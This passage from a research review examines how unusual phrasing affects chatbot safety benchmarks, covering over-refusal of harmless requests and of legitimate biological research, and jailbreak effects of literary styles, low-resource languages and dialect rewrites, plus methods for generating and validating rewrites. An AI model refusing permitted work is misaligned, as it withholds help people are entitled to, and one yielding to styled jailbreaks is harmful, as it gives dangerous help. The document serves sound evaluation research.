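In one of the three collections, many of the original prompts were already jailbreaks. The average unsafe rate was 32.1% for the originals but only about 11% when they were rewritten in a typical tone, so restyling seems to have removed whatever made them work.

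Emotional wording can also cause needless refusals. *EmoRSS* (2026) proposes a way to reduce them. Its test set adds a first-person statement of feeling before each request and leaves the request itself unchanged, which isolates the effect of emotion better than a complete rewrite does.

### Literary and scholarly styles

Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*. They rewrote harmful prompts from AILuminate in five styles that draw on folk tales, official jargon, textual interpretation, medieval theology and stream of consciousness. Across 31 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the unsafe compliance rate was 3.84% for the original prompts and ranged from 36.8% (stream of consciousness) to 64.7% (medieval theology) for the rewrites.

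This gap doesn't measure the effect of rare wording alone, because each rewrite also uses a template that gives the model a scholarly task, such as interpreting a text. Galisai and colleagues designed the templates so that the task would compete with refusal, and such competition is one of the four explanations for these failures discussed earlier. To separate the two effects, they would have had to test all four combinations of wording and task, but they tested only two.

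| | No added task | Added scholarly task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 3.84% | not tested |
| Unusual wording | not tested | 36.8% to 64.7% |

If plainly worded requests inside the templates also got unsafe answers about half the time, the unusual wording would have had little effect. If they almost never did, the wording would have had a large effect, alone or combined with the task.

Galisai and colleagues required each rewrite in the benchmark to keep the original request's harmful goal and hazard category, but they don't report checking whether DeepSeek V3.2, which wrote the rewrites, did this. A request rewritten as allegory or archaic theology could easily lose details or become milder.

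The judges would not have detected such a change, because the three models that voted on each response were given the response without the request. They were also instructed to choose "unsafe" when uncertain. This rule probably raised the rate of "unsafe" labels more for the rewrites than for the originals, since a long piece of textual analysis is harder to label confidently than a short refusal.

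Rates on the rewrites ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. The low rates show that models can withstand these prompts, but the benchmark doesn't test for over-refusal because it has no harmless requests in the same styles.

The results are still relevant to deliberate misuse, since an attacker can use any combination of style and task that works. They are much weaker evidence about the many rare wordings that occur in ordinary use, because few people would phrase a request this way.

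### Less common languages

Translation is a cleaner test than a scholarly template because it need not add a task. However, the study of West African languages in *LSR* changed more than the language. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 14 harmful requests in each of four languages, Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, and on English counterparts. To express how much refusal is lost, it defines Refusal Centroid Drift as

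RCD(L) = 1 − R_L / R_EN,

where R_L is the refusal rate in language L and R_EN is the rate in English. A value of 0 means that the model refuses equally often in both languages, and a value of 1 means that it never refuses in language L.

| Language | Refusal rate | Reported RCD | RCD from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 90% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yoruba | about 55% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | about 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
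| Hausa | about 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | about 35% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The reported values are the differences between the two refusal rates, so they don't follow from the formula. The metric shares its name with the earlier hypothesis about the model's internals, but it uses only refusal rates.

The English requests state the harmful aim directly, while many of the requests in other languages present it as history, folklore or fiction. A lower refusal rate in those languages could therefore come from the framing, the language or both. *LSR* concludes that language is the main factor, but it gives no separate refusal rates for English requests with the same framing.

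The method of counting refusals probably exaggerates the gap further. The classifier looked for English expressions such as "cannot assist", so it could count a refusal in Hausa as compliance. With only 14 requests per language, the difference between Yoruba and Igala is also only about three answers, too few to rank the languages. But the study describes one harmful answer in each of the four languages, so not all of the failures are measurement errors.

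Other studies also find fewer refusals in Yoruba. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two Llama models and Aya 101 refused many English prompts but none in Yoruba. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. But the models often gave little harmful help in Yoruba because they had not understood the request. The study therefore recommends reporting any measure of refusal or harm together with how often the model understood the prompts.

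*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used an automated classifier to sort 200 harmless answers that small models gave in Chinese or Hindi after retrieving web pages. Only 40% were real refusals. In 51.5%, the model either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. A benchmark that recorded only whether an answer was harmful would have counted all 200 as safe.

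The SORRY-Bench results for Malayalam suggest that a model that fails to understand prompts in a language may become more dangerous as its skills in that language improve, even if its safety training stays the same. *AfriGuard* (2026), which introduces a dataset for African languages, similarly warns that the link between safety and language proficiency can lead researchers to overestimate how well models refuse.

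The gap looks smaller in a test where a person's label overrode the automated judge's when the two disagreed. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards in other languages tend to lag only slightly behind English, and that protection against jailbreaks is weakest. This fits the small effects of translation that Demirkiran and Ernstberger found in the strongest commercial models they used as agent guards.

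Switching languages can also remove needless refusals. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. The prompts were about groups of people, and most of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity. The English words seem to have triggered the refusals, since the Swahili prompts asked for the same thing. Gemini refused none of the prompts in either language.

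### Dialects, mixed languages and non-native writing

Dialect has a similar effect on harmless prompts in at least two open models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested how Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B respond to 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. The instruction was in standard American English, African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. In other versions, the user said in standard English that they were Black, white or Singaporean.

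Instructions in dialect reduced refusals to nearly zero, while stating an identity increased them. Haq and Saldías call the first effect a "dialect jailbreak", but the sentence openings weren't harmful requests, so the result shows less over-refusal and doesn't establish that dialect gets people harmful help. Some safety behaviour may also have weakened, because responses to dialect were more negative about the people and groups they described, particularly on politics and religion.

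Only the instruction was in dialect, and the sentence opening stayed in standard English. The researchers did not collect the instructions from native speakers, but drafted them with help from a language model and checked them against descriptions of each dialect. A person who writes whole messages in African American English may get different results.

Filters may treat dialect in the opposite way from chatbots. Haq and Saldías cite research in which systems that detect harmful content disproportionately flagged text resembling African American English. A chatbot might therefore refuse harmless requests less often when they are written in dialect, while a filter in front of it blocks the same requests more often. Testing the chatbot and the filter separately would not measure the combined effect on users.

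Many people mix two languages in one sentence, and the direct evidence suggests that this has a small effect on safety. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested models that take spoken requests. Mixing English with another language lowered the average refusal rate from 81.5% to 79.3%, and most of the lost refusals were replaced by evasive answers rather than harmful ones. Mixtures of two languages other than English were more dangerous.

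*Going PLACES* (2026) collected prompts for image generators and translated the mixed-language ones into English. For 2.13% of the prompts, ShieldGemma, a safety filter, flagged the English version but passed the mixed one. By contrast, the survey *Code Mixologist* (2026) describes language mixing as a potent attack that succeeds more often as attackers add languages, especially less common ones. Both claims can be true, because someone who speaks Hindi and English at home does not write like an attacker who combines as many languages as possible.

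There is little direct evidence on how non-native writing affects safety. Haq and Saldías describe an earlier study in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered questions after reading a short biography that described the user as having limited English. The models withheld information more often, made more errors and sometimes became condescending. But they were reacting to the description of the user, since the questions didn't contain non-native English. The misspellings in SORRY-Bench raised compliance by three points on average, though misspellings are only one feature of non-native writing.

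### Indirect expressions of distress

People often use indirect language without trying to evade anything. Someone who is thinking about suicide may hint at it, use slang or describe a feeling in metaphor. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that this is common. Such wording may be rare in a benchmark even if it is common among the people the benchmark is supposed to protect.

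Messages that disclose suicidal thoughts don't fit well into the usual choice between refusal and compliance. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) points out that people who send them are typically expressing distress, not asking for harmful help, and it distinguishes refusing to assist with harm from refusing to engage with the person. A model that replies only that it can't discuss the subject would pass many safety tests without supporting someone who needed it.

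A model can also fail by missing an implied sign of suicide risk and giving a cheerful or purely factual answer. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* tests whether models recognise the implied risk, and then whether they respond with empathy and encourage the person to seek help. According to the paper, models can respond appropriately to explicit posts but frequently miss subtle ones, and some of their answers could make matters worse. The paper dates from early 2025, so today's models may do better.

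Judging these responses takes more than a safe or unsafe label. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), participants role-played different clients in a live chat and labelled every response. Among other qualities, they looked for clear acknowledgement of what the person had said, empathy, and encouragement to seek help. Testing a single message can't show whether the model keeps responding this way throughout a conversation, and a late refusal may have its own drawbacks. Users interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) experienced refusals as a rupture in a relationship that the chatbot's earlier warmth had encouraged.

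Benchmarks have tended to neglect self-harm. In the ten datasets that Xie and colleagues reviewed, requests about self-harm were less than a third as common as requests about fraud. Adding indirect wordings of those few requests would still not cover people who never request anything harmful, so a benchmark needs separate items for them, with different standards for a good response.

### Which departures have large effects?

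The evidence for a large effect is strongest for less common languages, though only some models show it. Several models refused far less often in a language they could answer in than in English, and translating a request need not add an argument or a task that could also affect refusals. The gap is much smaller in the strongest models, and poor understanding of a language can hide the problem. A result for one model and language is therefore weak evidence about another pair.

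Within English, technical vocabulary has the most consistent effect in the SORRY-Bench comparison. Slang and dialect raise compliance noticeably in some models and lower it in others. Emotional tone seems to affect which requests fail more than how many fail. Misspellings and everyday mixing of two languages usually make little difference on average.

Persuasion and scholarly templates have the largest measured effects, but no one yet knows how much of those effects comes from the wording. To find out, the studies would have to add the same arguments and tasks to plainly worded requests.

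Rarity alone is a poor guide to which unusual styles, dialects and languages a benchmark should include. Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo each have tens of millions of native speakers, while almost nobody writes chatbot requests in the style of medieval theology.

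## How can a benchmark be expanded with rare phrasings?

Evaluators can reword a seed prompt using fixed rules, translation software or a language model, or they can collect wordings from real users. Rules and translation need few resources but produce a narrow range of wordings. A language model can write in almost any style, but it tends to produce common wordings unless its instructions are specific. Evaluators can determine how rare a wording is among users only from records of real requests, which few researchers can access.

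| Method | Main cost | Kind of rarity it can reach | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based edits | Almost none | Low probability under a model | Errors nobody would make |
| Translation there and back | Translation fees | Little of any kind | Small shifts in meaning |
| Rule-based language mixing | Translation fees | Rare among all users, common among bilinguals | Mixing too regular to be natural |
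| Rewriting by a language model | Model fees and checking | Any, with suitable instructions | Common wording, refused seeds |
| Catalogue of dialects or user types | Review by native speakers | Rare among all users or in training text | Caricature |
| Sampling from chat logs | Access, sorting and privacy | Rare among users | Few harmful requests |
| Search by style and topic | Many calls to several models | None in particular | Keeps only wordings that work |

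### Rules, translation and language mixing

The simplest method applies the same edit to every seed. A program can swap neighbouring letters, drop articles or replace words from a list of synonyms. It can process thousands of seeds in seconds without refusals, and anyone can repeat the process exactly. Misspelled text has a low probability under a language model, so letter swaps make a seed rarer in that sense. But people's typing errors depend on their keyboards and spelling habits, and random swaps don't imitate either. Rules also ignore context, so replacing "get" with "obtain" would produce sentences like "How do I obtain red wine out of a white shirt?"

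Translating a seed into another language and back changes the wording with less risk of nonsense. Zhou and colleagues used languages very different from English, so that the sentence would not simply return unchanged. Their program tried Japanese, Finnish, Arabic, Korean, Turkish, Hungarian and Vietnamese in that order. It measured how much the result resembled the original, character by character:

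similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both texts.

The program kept the first result with a similarity between 0.30 and 0.88. It flagged results of 0.95 or more as nearly identical and results of 0.30 or less as possibly changed in meaning. A person reviewed seeds that failed the checks, and the program never substituted other text.

This method is good for testing ordinary rewording but poor at producing rare phrasings, because translation software is built to return fluent, typical sentences.

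For mixed-language rewrites, Zhou and colleagues followed a linguistic theory in which one language supplies the grammar of a sentence and the other supplies some of its parts. In their rewrites, English supplies the grammar and Chinese supplies the noun phrases. This mixes the languages within the sentence, unlike attaching a translation to an English request. The pattern is more regular than natural speech, though, because bilingual people don't switch at every noun phrase.

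### Why "paraphrase this" returns common wording

A language model seems the obvious tool for producing variety, but its training works against this. Developers usually train a chatbot on people's ratings of responses, and people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference *typicality bias*. They describe the rating that a response receives as

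reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability under the base model) + noise,

where the base model is the model before this stage of training. If α is above zero, people give higher ratings to more typical text even when it is no more useful.

The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of responses. Both responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

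Training on such ratings makes common responses more common still. Among responses that are equally useful,

probability after training ∝ (probability before training)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β,

where β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to the base model.

Suppose a base model uses the 1,000 wordings of the shirt question as often as people do in the earlier example, and all the wordings are equally good. If γ is 2, the share of the most common wording rises from 13.4% to 61%, while the combined share of the 900 rarest falls from 31% to about 0.5%. An evaluator who asked the resulting model for a hundred separate paraphrases would probably get at most one of these rare wordings.

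Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested tasks such as jokes, stories and simulated dialogue, but not paraphrasing, so applying their theory to rewriting is an inference. It is plausible because the theory predicts the strongest effect when outputs are almost equally useful, as paraphrases of a sentence are. *PRISM* (2026) still describes trained models as mostly producing a small set of familiar outputs.

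### Asking for candidates with probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy called *verbalized sampling*, in which the user asks for several responses instead of one, along with an estimate of each response's probability. For example, a prompt might ask for five wordings of the shirt question, each with a probability below 0.10. They think this works because the most typical answer to a request for a distribution is a varied set, whereas the most typical answer to "tell me a joke" is one well-known joke.

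In creative writing, the method produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from a direct request. Lower probability thresholds gave more varied results, and larger models benefited more. Asking for too many responses at once reduced their quality, so the researchers made several smaller requests.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, used the method for a purpose closer to safety benchmarks. They studied agents that operate a computer for a user and sometimes do damage nobody asked for. From 66 harmless tasks they produced 361 slightly altered instructions, each paired with a harm that might result. Each instruction cost about a dollar to produce.

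To test whether verbalized sampling helped, Jones and colleagues also had models write each instruction in a separate request, for all the tasks that used the operating system's own programs. Verbalized sampling gave more diverse instructions in every combination of model and number of instructions they tried. Many of the altered instructions deliberately leave out details of the task, however, so they are not rewrites in the strict sense.

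Another comparison, in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), found little benefit. It tested the method against a prompt that simply asks for all the answers at once, using questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers, also asking for probabilities raised Llama 8B's coverage from 92.4% to 93.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%.

The two results are compatible. Jones and colleagues compared verbalized sampling with separate requests, in which a model has no way to avoid repeating itself. Much of the gain may therefore come from asking for many answers at once, with or without probabilities. In their creative tasks, though, Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that verbalized sampling produced more diversity than a plain list, so the probabilities may help there. An evaluator who wants rewrites should also try a plain list.

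A model's stated probability for a wording also doesn't measure how often users type it. Users might type a wording with a stated probability of 0.02 often or never, so evaluators need to measure rarity separately.

### Setting rules for the rewrites

A more controlled approach is to specify how each rewrite should differ from the seed. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2026) do this in *Say It Another Way* with a framework called AUGMENT. They call it "user-grounded" because its types of rewrite are meant to match how people vary their language. But the rules come from published studies of paraphrase, formality and dialect, not from records of chatbot users, which are hard to obtain for privacy reasons.

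GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 each received a rule, examples and a list of things not to change. They returned up to five candidate rewrites per sentence, ranked from best to worst. The table shows the five types of rewrite with an example of each. The dialect example is from the study, and the others are invented. The last column gives the share of rewrites accepted by AUGMENT's automatic checks that human annotators also considered valid.

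| Type | Example | Valid among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | get red wine *out of* a shirt → *off* a shirt | 89% |
| Synonyms | *get* red wine out → *clean* red wine out | 67% |
| Active or passive voice | I stained the shirt → The shirt was stained by me | 43% |
| Formal style | Can I save this shirt? → Is it possible to restore this garment? | 93% |
| African American English | They are walking too fast → They walking too fast | 83% |

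The automatic checks cover three qualities. *Instruction adherence* means the rewrite made the requested change and no other. AUGMENT tests this with software that labels parts of speech or detects passive voice, formality or dialect. *Semantic similarity* means the meaning stayed the same. AUGMENT uses a sentence encoder to compare the rewrite with the original and requires a similarity of at least 0.75. *Realism* means a person could plausibly write the sentence. AUGMENT measures this with perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. The rewrite's perplexity may be at most 2.5 times that of the original.

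Chataigner and colleagues set the thresholds by comparing the checks with human judgments of 4,452 rewrites. Changing the voice was the hardest task. Only 33% of GPT-4o's attempts and 39% of DeepSeek's were valid, and more than half of the rewrites that passed the automatic checks were still faulty.

The realism check is a particular problem for rare phrasings because it rejects improbable texts, and "rare" can mean improbable. A strict limit would remove much of the rare language that the benchmark is supposed to cover. The wine question in Scots might well fail the check. In AUGMENT, the realism check lowered agreement with the annotators most for African American English. Chataigner and colleagues suspect that the small model they used to calculate perplexity is biased against the dialect. The human labels for these rewrites are also uncertain, because none of the three annotators had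 formal expertise in the dialect.

### What AUGMENT found

Chataigner and colleagues tested nine open models on BBQ, a test of social bias, and on eight subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. For comparison, they had the same two rewriting models paraphrase the text without any rule for how to reword it. On average, the two kinds of rewrite had similarly small effects. Accuracy changed by at most 1.8% of its original value on BBQ and 3.8% on MMLU.

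The averages hid differences between types of rewrite. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on BBQ changed by only 0.1% overall, but it rose by 1.9% with formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. For the strongest model, Gemma 3 12B, changing the voice lowered accuracy by 7.3% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on those about sexual orientation. Unconstrained paraphrases lowered its accuracy by 3.5% on the disability questions and raised it by 0.2% on the sexual orientation questions.

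Chataigner and colleagues also ran their checks on paraphrases that models wrote without being given a rule. They found mostly formal style and synonyms, with very few changes of preposition. The exact proportions are uncertain because the checks accept too many rewrites, but the result directly supports the prediction that "paraphrase this" returns a narrow range of wordings.

Some of the larger effects deserve less weight. Falcon 7B Instruct's accuracy on MMLU rose by a relative 6% with synonyms, or about 1.5 points, but the model started at 24.9% and was probably guessing, since guessing among four options gives 25%. Gemma's accuracy in abstract algebra fell by almost 12% when the voice changed. That part of MMLU has 100 questions, so the drop would be about seven answers if the model started at its overall accuracy of 57%, and many of the rewrites may have been faulty.

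Whenever no candidate passed the checks, AUGMENT kept the original sentence. This keeps the dataset complete, but including original sentences in the rewritten set makes the effect of wording look smaller than it is. A safety benchmark should instead mark those rewrites as missing.

AUGMENT's main lesson for safety tests is to record the type of every rewrite and report results for each type separately. Its results do not show how wording affects refusals, because both tests it uses have fixed answer options.

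### Dialects, user types and expert review

Evaluators can also start by listing the dialects, ages, professions or levels of English that the benchmark should cover, rather than a set of edits. A writer or model then rewords each seed as someone from one of these groups might. This produces wordings that are rare overall but common within some group. A model may caricature a dialect, however, because it tends to pack every well-known feature into one sentence, whereas speakers use them selectively.

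*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) combined automatic rewriting with expert review. It covers 314 kinds of risk taken from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Language models drafted requests for each kind, with instructions to imitate people of different ages, backgrounds and language skills. Experts then edited each request, usually in two or three rounds.

GPT-4o then rewrote each request twice, once in an "uncommon dialect" and once with a claim of support from an authority. Experts reviewed and corrected these versions too. The final set has 5,694 prompts, three times 1,898, which fits one original and two rewrites for each request. If an expert needed two minutes per rewrite, reviewing all 3,796 would take about 127 hours.

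Expert review should catch nonsense and rewrites that have lost their harmful purpose. But Zeng and colleagues had the experts check whether a prompt still belonged to its risk category. This is a looser standard than checking whether the prompt kept its original intent, because two prompts in the same category can be requests for different things.

Their notion of dialect is also broad, covering non-standard vocabulary, grammar and syntax from both dialect speakers and people still learning English. One of their examples begins "Mate, can ya", which sounds more like a caricature than something a person would type. A catalogue would be more informative if it named each variety and people who use that variety reviewed the rewrites. The version with an authority's support adds a reason to comply, so it changes more than the wording.

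### When the rewriting model refuses

The rewriting model may refuse to reword harmful seeds, and it will most likely refuse the most harmful ones. Chataigner and colleagues expect this difficulty with hateful language. If evaluators drop the refused seeds without reporting it, the rewritten set is milder than the original, and comparing the two is misleading even if wording has no effect.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 seeds, and 30 are so serious that the rewriting model refuses to reword them. The tested model gives unsafe answers to 14 of the other 70 and to none of the 30, whatever the wording. Its unsafe compliance rate is then 14% on the 100 canonical phrasings but 20% on the 70 rewrites. The difference comes entirely from the missing seeds, but it looks as if rewording made the model less safe.

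Comparing both wordings on the same 70 seeds removes the false effect. The result then applies only to the milder requests, and the benchmark still lacks rare phrasings for the more serious ones. Evaluators should report how many seeds each rewriting method lost and how serious those seeds were.

A model that doesn't refuse to rewrite a seed may still soften it, which is harder to notice than a refusal. Translation software doesn't refuse, and it also kept the intent more often in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Their judge considered the intent preserved in 92% to 94% of the machine-translated rewrites, but in only 82% of the language model's indirect questions.

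### Sampling from chat logs

Logs of real conversations are the only source that contains both the wordings and their frequencies. To use them, an evaluator would search for requests similar to a seed, have people confirm which ones share its intent, and remove names and other personal details. The remaining requests are real wordings of the seed, and their counts provide an estimate of the usage distribution.

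The method works best for harmless intents, because people ask common questions often enough to provide many wordings. For a specific harmful request, even a million conversations may contain only a few examples or none. An evaluator could instead take writing habits from harmless messages, such as omitting punctuation or telling a long story before the question, and apply them to harmful seeds. This assumes that people with harmful aims write like everyone else, which nobody has established.

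A log also misses many of the rare wordings. In the example with 1,000 wordings of the shirt question, a random sample of 100 requests would contain about 63 different wordings, and the wordings it missed would account for about half of all requests. Methods that generate new wordings are therefore useful even to a company with access to all its logs.

### Searching by style and topic

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) introduced a way to search for varied, effective harmful prompts. It arranges prompts in a grid, with topics along one side and styles along the other, and keeps one prompt in each cell. A language model repeatedly alters existing prompts to suit other cells. If a judge finds that a new prompt gets a more harmful answer than the cell's current prompt, the new one replaces it. Among later versions, *Ruby Teaming* (2024) adds a memory of earlier alterations, and *RainbowPlus* (2025) can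 keep several prompts in a cell.

With ten topics and ten styles, the grid has 100 cells, and each empty cell marks an untested combination. But the search covers only the styles on the list. Two prompts in the same row share a topic but not necessarily an intent, so a difference in their results could come from the request rather than the style. A benchmark of rewrites would need one seed prompt per row and a check that every rewrite keeps the seed's intent.

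Searching for failures also makes a model look worse than it is in ordinary use, because the set contains the most harmful prompt found for each cell rather than a typical one. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts had the same weakness, since they came from cases where earlier models misbehaved.

Jones and colleagues measured how far such prompts depend on the model used to find them. Their system revised each instruction up to ten times based on the agent's behaviour, and between 69% and 86% of its successes required at least one revision. The researchers then gave 117 confirmed instructions to seven other agents, three times each. The share that caused unsafe behaviour at least once ranged from 35% to 54% across these agents, and was below half for most of them.

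An evaluator can still use a search to find wordings for a representative benchmark if they choose rewrites without looking at how any model responds. For example, they could keep the first valid rewrite in each cell of the grid, or a random one.

### One question, three methods

The shirt question shows how the results of different methods compare. The rewrites in this table are invented.

| Method | Steps | Result |
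|---|---|---|
| Rule-based edit | Drop the article, swap two neighbouring letters | How do I get red wien out of white shirt? |
| Translation there and back | English to Finnish to English, then measure similarity | How can I remove red wine from a white shirt? |
| Verbalized sampling | Ask for several improbable wordings, then check each | Is there any hope for a white shirt that met a glass of merlot? |

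The first result preserves the intent and looks like a hurried message. But "wien" could be a mistake that few people make, and the rule doesn't show how common it is.

The second rewrite passes the check that Zhou and colleagues used. The two sentences have 88 characters in total and 34 matching ones, so their similarity is 2 × 34 / 88, or 0.77. But many people would use this wording, so it doesn't add a rare phrasing.

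The third candidate has rare wording, but a person could answer "yes" without explaining how to remove the stain. The evaluator could fix this by adding "and how do I save it?" Another candidate might ask about "a white cotton shirt", a detail that the seed lacks and that could change the advice. The method that produces the rarest wording here also needs the most checking.

### Keeping the wording and changing the risk

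All these methods reword a request without changing its intent. A benchmark can also do the opposite, keeping the wording but changing the risk, to test whether a model responds to what a request asks for or only to how it sounds. For example, "How do I get red wine out of a white shirt?" and "How do I get blood out of a white shirt?" have the same form. Both are harmless, since the blood could be from a nosebleed, but the second sounds more suspicious.

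*RefusalBench* applies this design to biological research. Its main set has 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group give the same kind of task with a harmless, a borderline and a potentially dangerous biological target. The researchers assigned the targets to these levels using public databases and official lists. They also checked that prompts at the three levels had similar lengths and that no technical keyword occurred at only one level, because a model could have used such differences to tell the levels apart.

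The prompts aren't matched exactly. In a printed sample, they also differ in some verbs and in the software they name, and a test with 47 prompts per level could miss a moderate difference in length. Even so, they are far more comparable than harmful and harmless requests from separate benchmarks.

Matched items allow a score that rewards telling the levels apart. Youden's J is a standard measure of this kind:

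J = share of risky items refused − share of harmless items refused.

A model that refuses 90% of both risky and harmless items gets a J of 0, the same as a model that refuses nothing. In the tests of May 2026, Grok 4.20 had the highest J of the 19 models, 0.79, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting risky items.

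*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) also pairs routine tasks with risky ones. When models received the tasks as ordinary requests, they refused legitimate research more often than the constructed threats. Some of those threats hide their risk, so a model can't recognise them from the plain text alone. The refusals suggest that the models reacted more to alarming language than to danger.

Evaluators can test rare phrasings by combining the designs of the two benchmarks, though neither was designed for this. They would write both the risky and the harmless item in each matched pair in a common wording and a rare one, which gives four prompts. If a model distinguishes the risky item from the harmless one only in the common wording, its judgment doesn't extend to the rare wording. If it refuses both items in the rare wording, it is probably reacting to the unusual style.

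### Keeping some rewrite types secret

Once a benchmark is public, developers can train their models on it, either deliberately or by collecting it from the web. Zhou and colleagues released their rewrites, and Chataigner and colleagues released the code and instructions behind theirs. These releases let other researchers check and reuse the work, but they also let developers generate as much training data in the same styles as they want. Keeping some prompts secret, as AILuminate does, protects against memorised items but not against a model that has learned the published types of rewrite.

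Evaluators can keep whole types of rephrasing unpublished to check whether a model's improvement extends beyond the published ones. They might release rewrites in formal style and mixed languages but withhold one dialect and one kind of indirect question. Suppose a model's unsafe compliance rate is 15% on both sets at first. If a later version scores 3% on the published types and 13% on the withheld ones, most of the improvement is specific to the published types. Such a gap seems realistic because when Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models on paraphrases, the benefit was less reliable in styles absent from the training data.

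The secret types should differ in kind from the public ones, because a second set of machine-translated rewrites would share the patterns of the first. Each secret type also needs harmless rewrites, as the public ones do.

If the rewrites are secret, outsiders can't check whether they preserve the intent, so an independent group should review them. The prompts also reach a company's servers whenever evaluators test its model there, and the company could keep them. Evaluators can periodically replace the secret types of rewrite and publish the old ones, so other researchers can examine how earlier scores came about.

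## How can we tell that a rewrite keeps the original intent?

A rewrite keeps the original intent if a full answer to it would also fully answer the original request, and if the two requests seem equally harmful. Evaluators can compare the two wordings with software, or ask a model or people to judge them. All these methods produce errors, and those based on similarity tend to reject the rare wordings that a benchmark needs most. Evaluators also have to check the tested model's answers, since a model can respond to a harmful request without supplying what the user asked for.

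### What has to stay the same

A rewrite that keeps the original intent leaves four things unchanged. Each of these invented rewrites of "How do I get red wine out of a white shirt?" changes one of them.

| Must stay fixed | Faulty rewrite | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The thing asked for | Why does red wine stain a white shirt? | An explanation would do instead of instructions |
| Specificity | How do I get stains out of clothes? | General advice would do |
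| Degree of harm | How do I make red wine on a white shirt less noticeable? | A weaker result would do |
| Apparent purpose | How do I get red wine out of a white shirt I took without asking? | The person now seems to have something to hide |

Because the shirt question is harmless, the example for degree of harm changes how much of the stain has to go.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark for testing safety judges, similarly requires a transformed request to keep the seed's main subject, action, target and direction of judgment. This rule doesn't mention purpose, and several of the benchmark's transformations change the purpose by adding a role or a story.

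A rewrite can change the intent, which researchers call *drift*, and this can raise or lower the measured rate of unsafe answers. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10 of 100 harmful seeds and refuses the other 90, whatever the wording. An evaluator rewrites all 100, but 20 of the rewrites lose their harmful part, including 2 of the 10 that the model would have answered. The model now gives 8 unsafe answers and 20 harmless ones. The failure rate is 28% if the evaluator counts every non-refusal, and 8% if the evaluator counts only answers that give the harmful help the seed asked for. Since both rates differ from the original 10%, the evaluator would conclude either way that wording matters, although in this example it has no effect.

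Zhou and colleagues suspect that the first kind of error inflated success rates in earlier studies of translated requests, which did not check whether the translations kept the intent. They also think that newer models handle translated requests more safely, so drift may explain only part of the difference.

### An early warning from synonym swaps

Researchers faced this problem before they began testing chatbots for refusals. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) avoided paraphrases because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Instead, it added a sentence to a passage and tested whether software could still answer questions about the passage.

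*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examines two programs designed to fool text classifiers by replacing words with synonyms while keeping the meaning. In one film review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's output changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack, although "baffling" arguably does make the review negative.

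Morris and colleagues asked people whether two programs' changes to texts preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70, both below the 4 that the researchers considered the minimum. The researchers advise against asking how "similar" two texts are, because people may call texts similar when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning.

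They then tightened the first program's limits. Swapped words needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the originals, and whole sentences needed 0.98. A grammar checker also rejected rewrites that introduced new errors. People's average ratings rose to about 4, but the attack's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Much of the classifiers' apparent weakness had evidently come from changes in meaning. The stricter limits probably also removed some valid rewrites, so we can't attribute the whole drop to those changes.

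A limit of 0.98 is workable for a program that changes only a few words. Almost any rewrite in dialect or an unusual style would fail it.

### Why similarity rejects rare wordings

The simplest automatic check counts the words that the original and the rewrite share. This table uses Jaccard similarity, introduced earlier, for that check. The two valid rewrites are among the rare wordings from the first section.

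| Rewrite | Same intent? | Word overlap with the seed |
|---|---|---|
| How do I get white wine out of a red shirt? | No | 1.00 |
| How do I get red wine onto a white shirt? | No | 0.75 |
| knocked merlot all down my white shirt, can it be saved and how | Yes | 0.14 |
| By what means might one banish claret from a shirt of snowy hue? | Yes | 0.14 |

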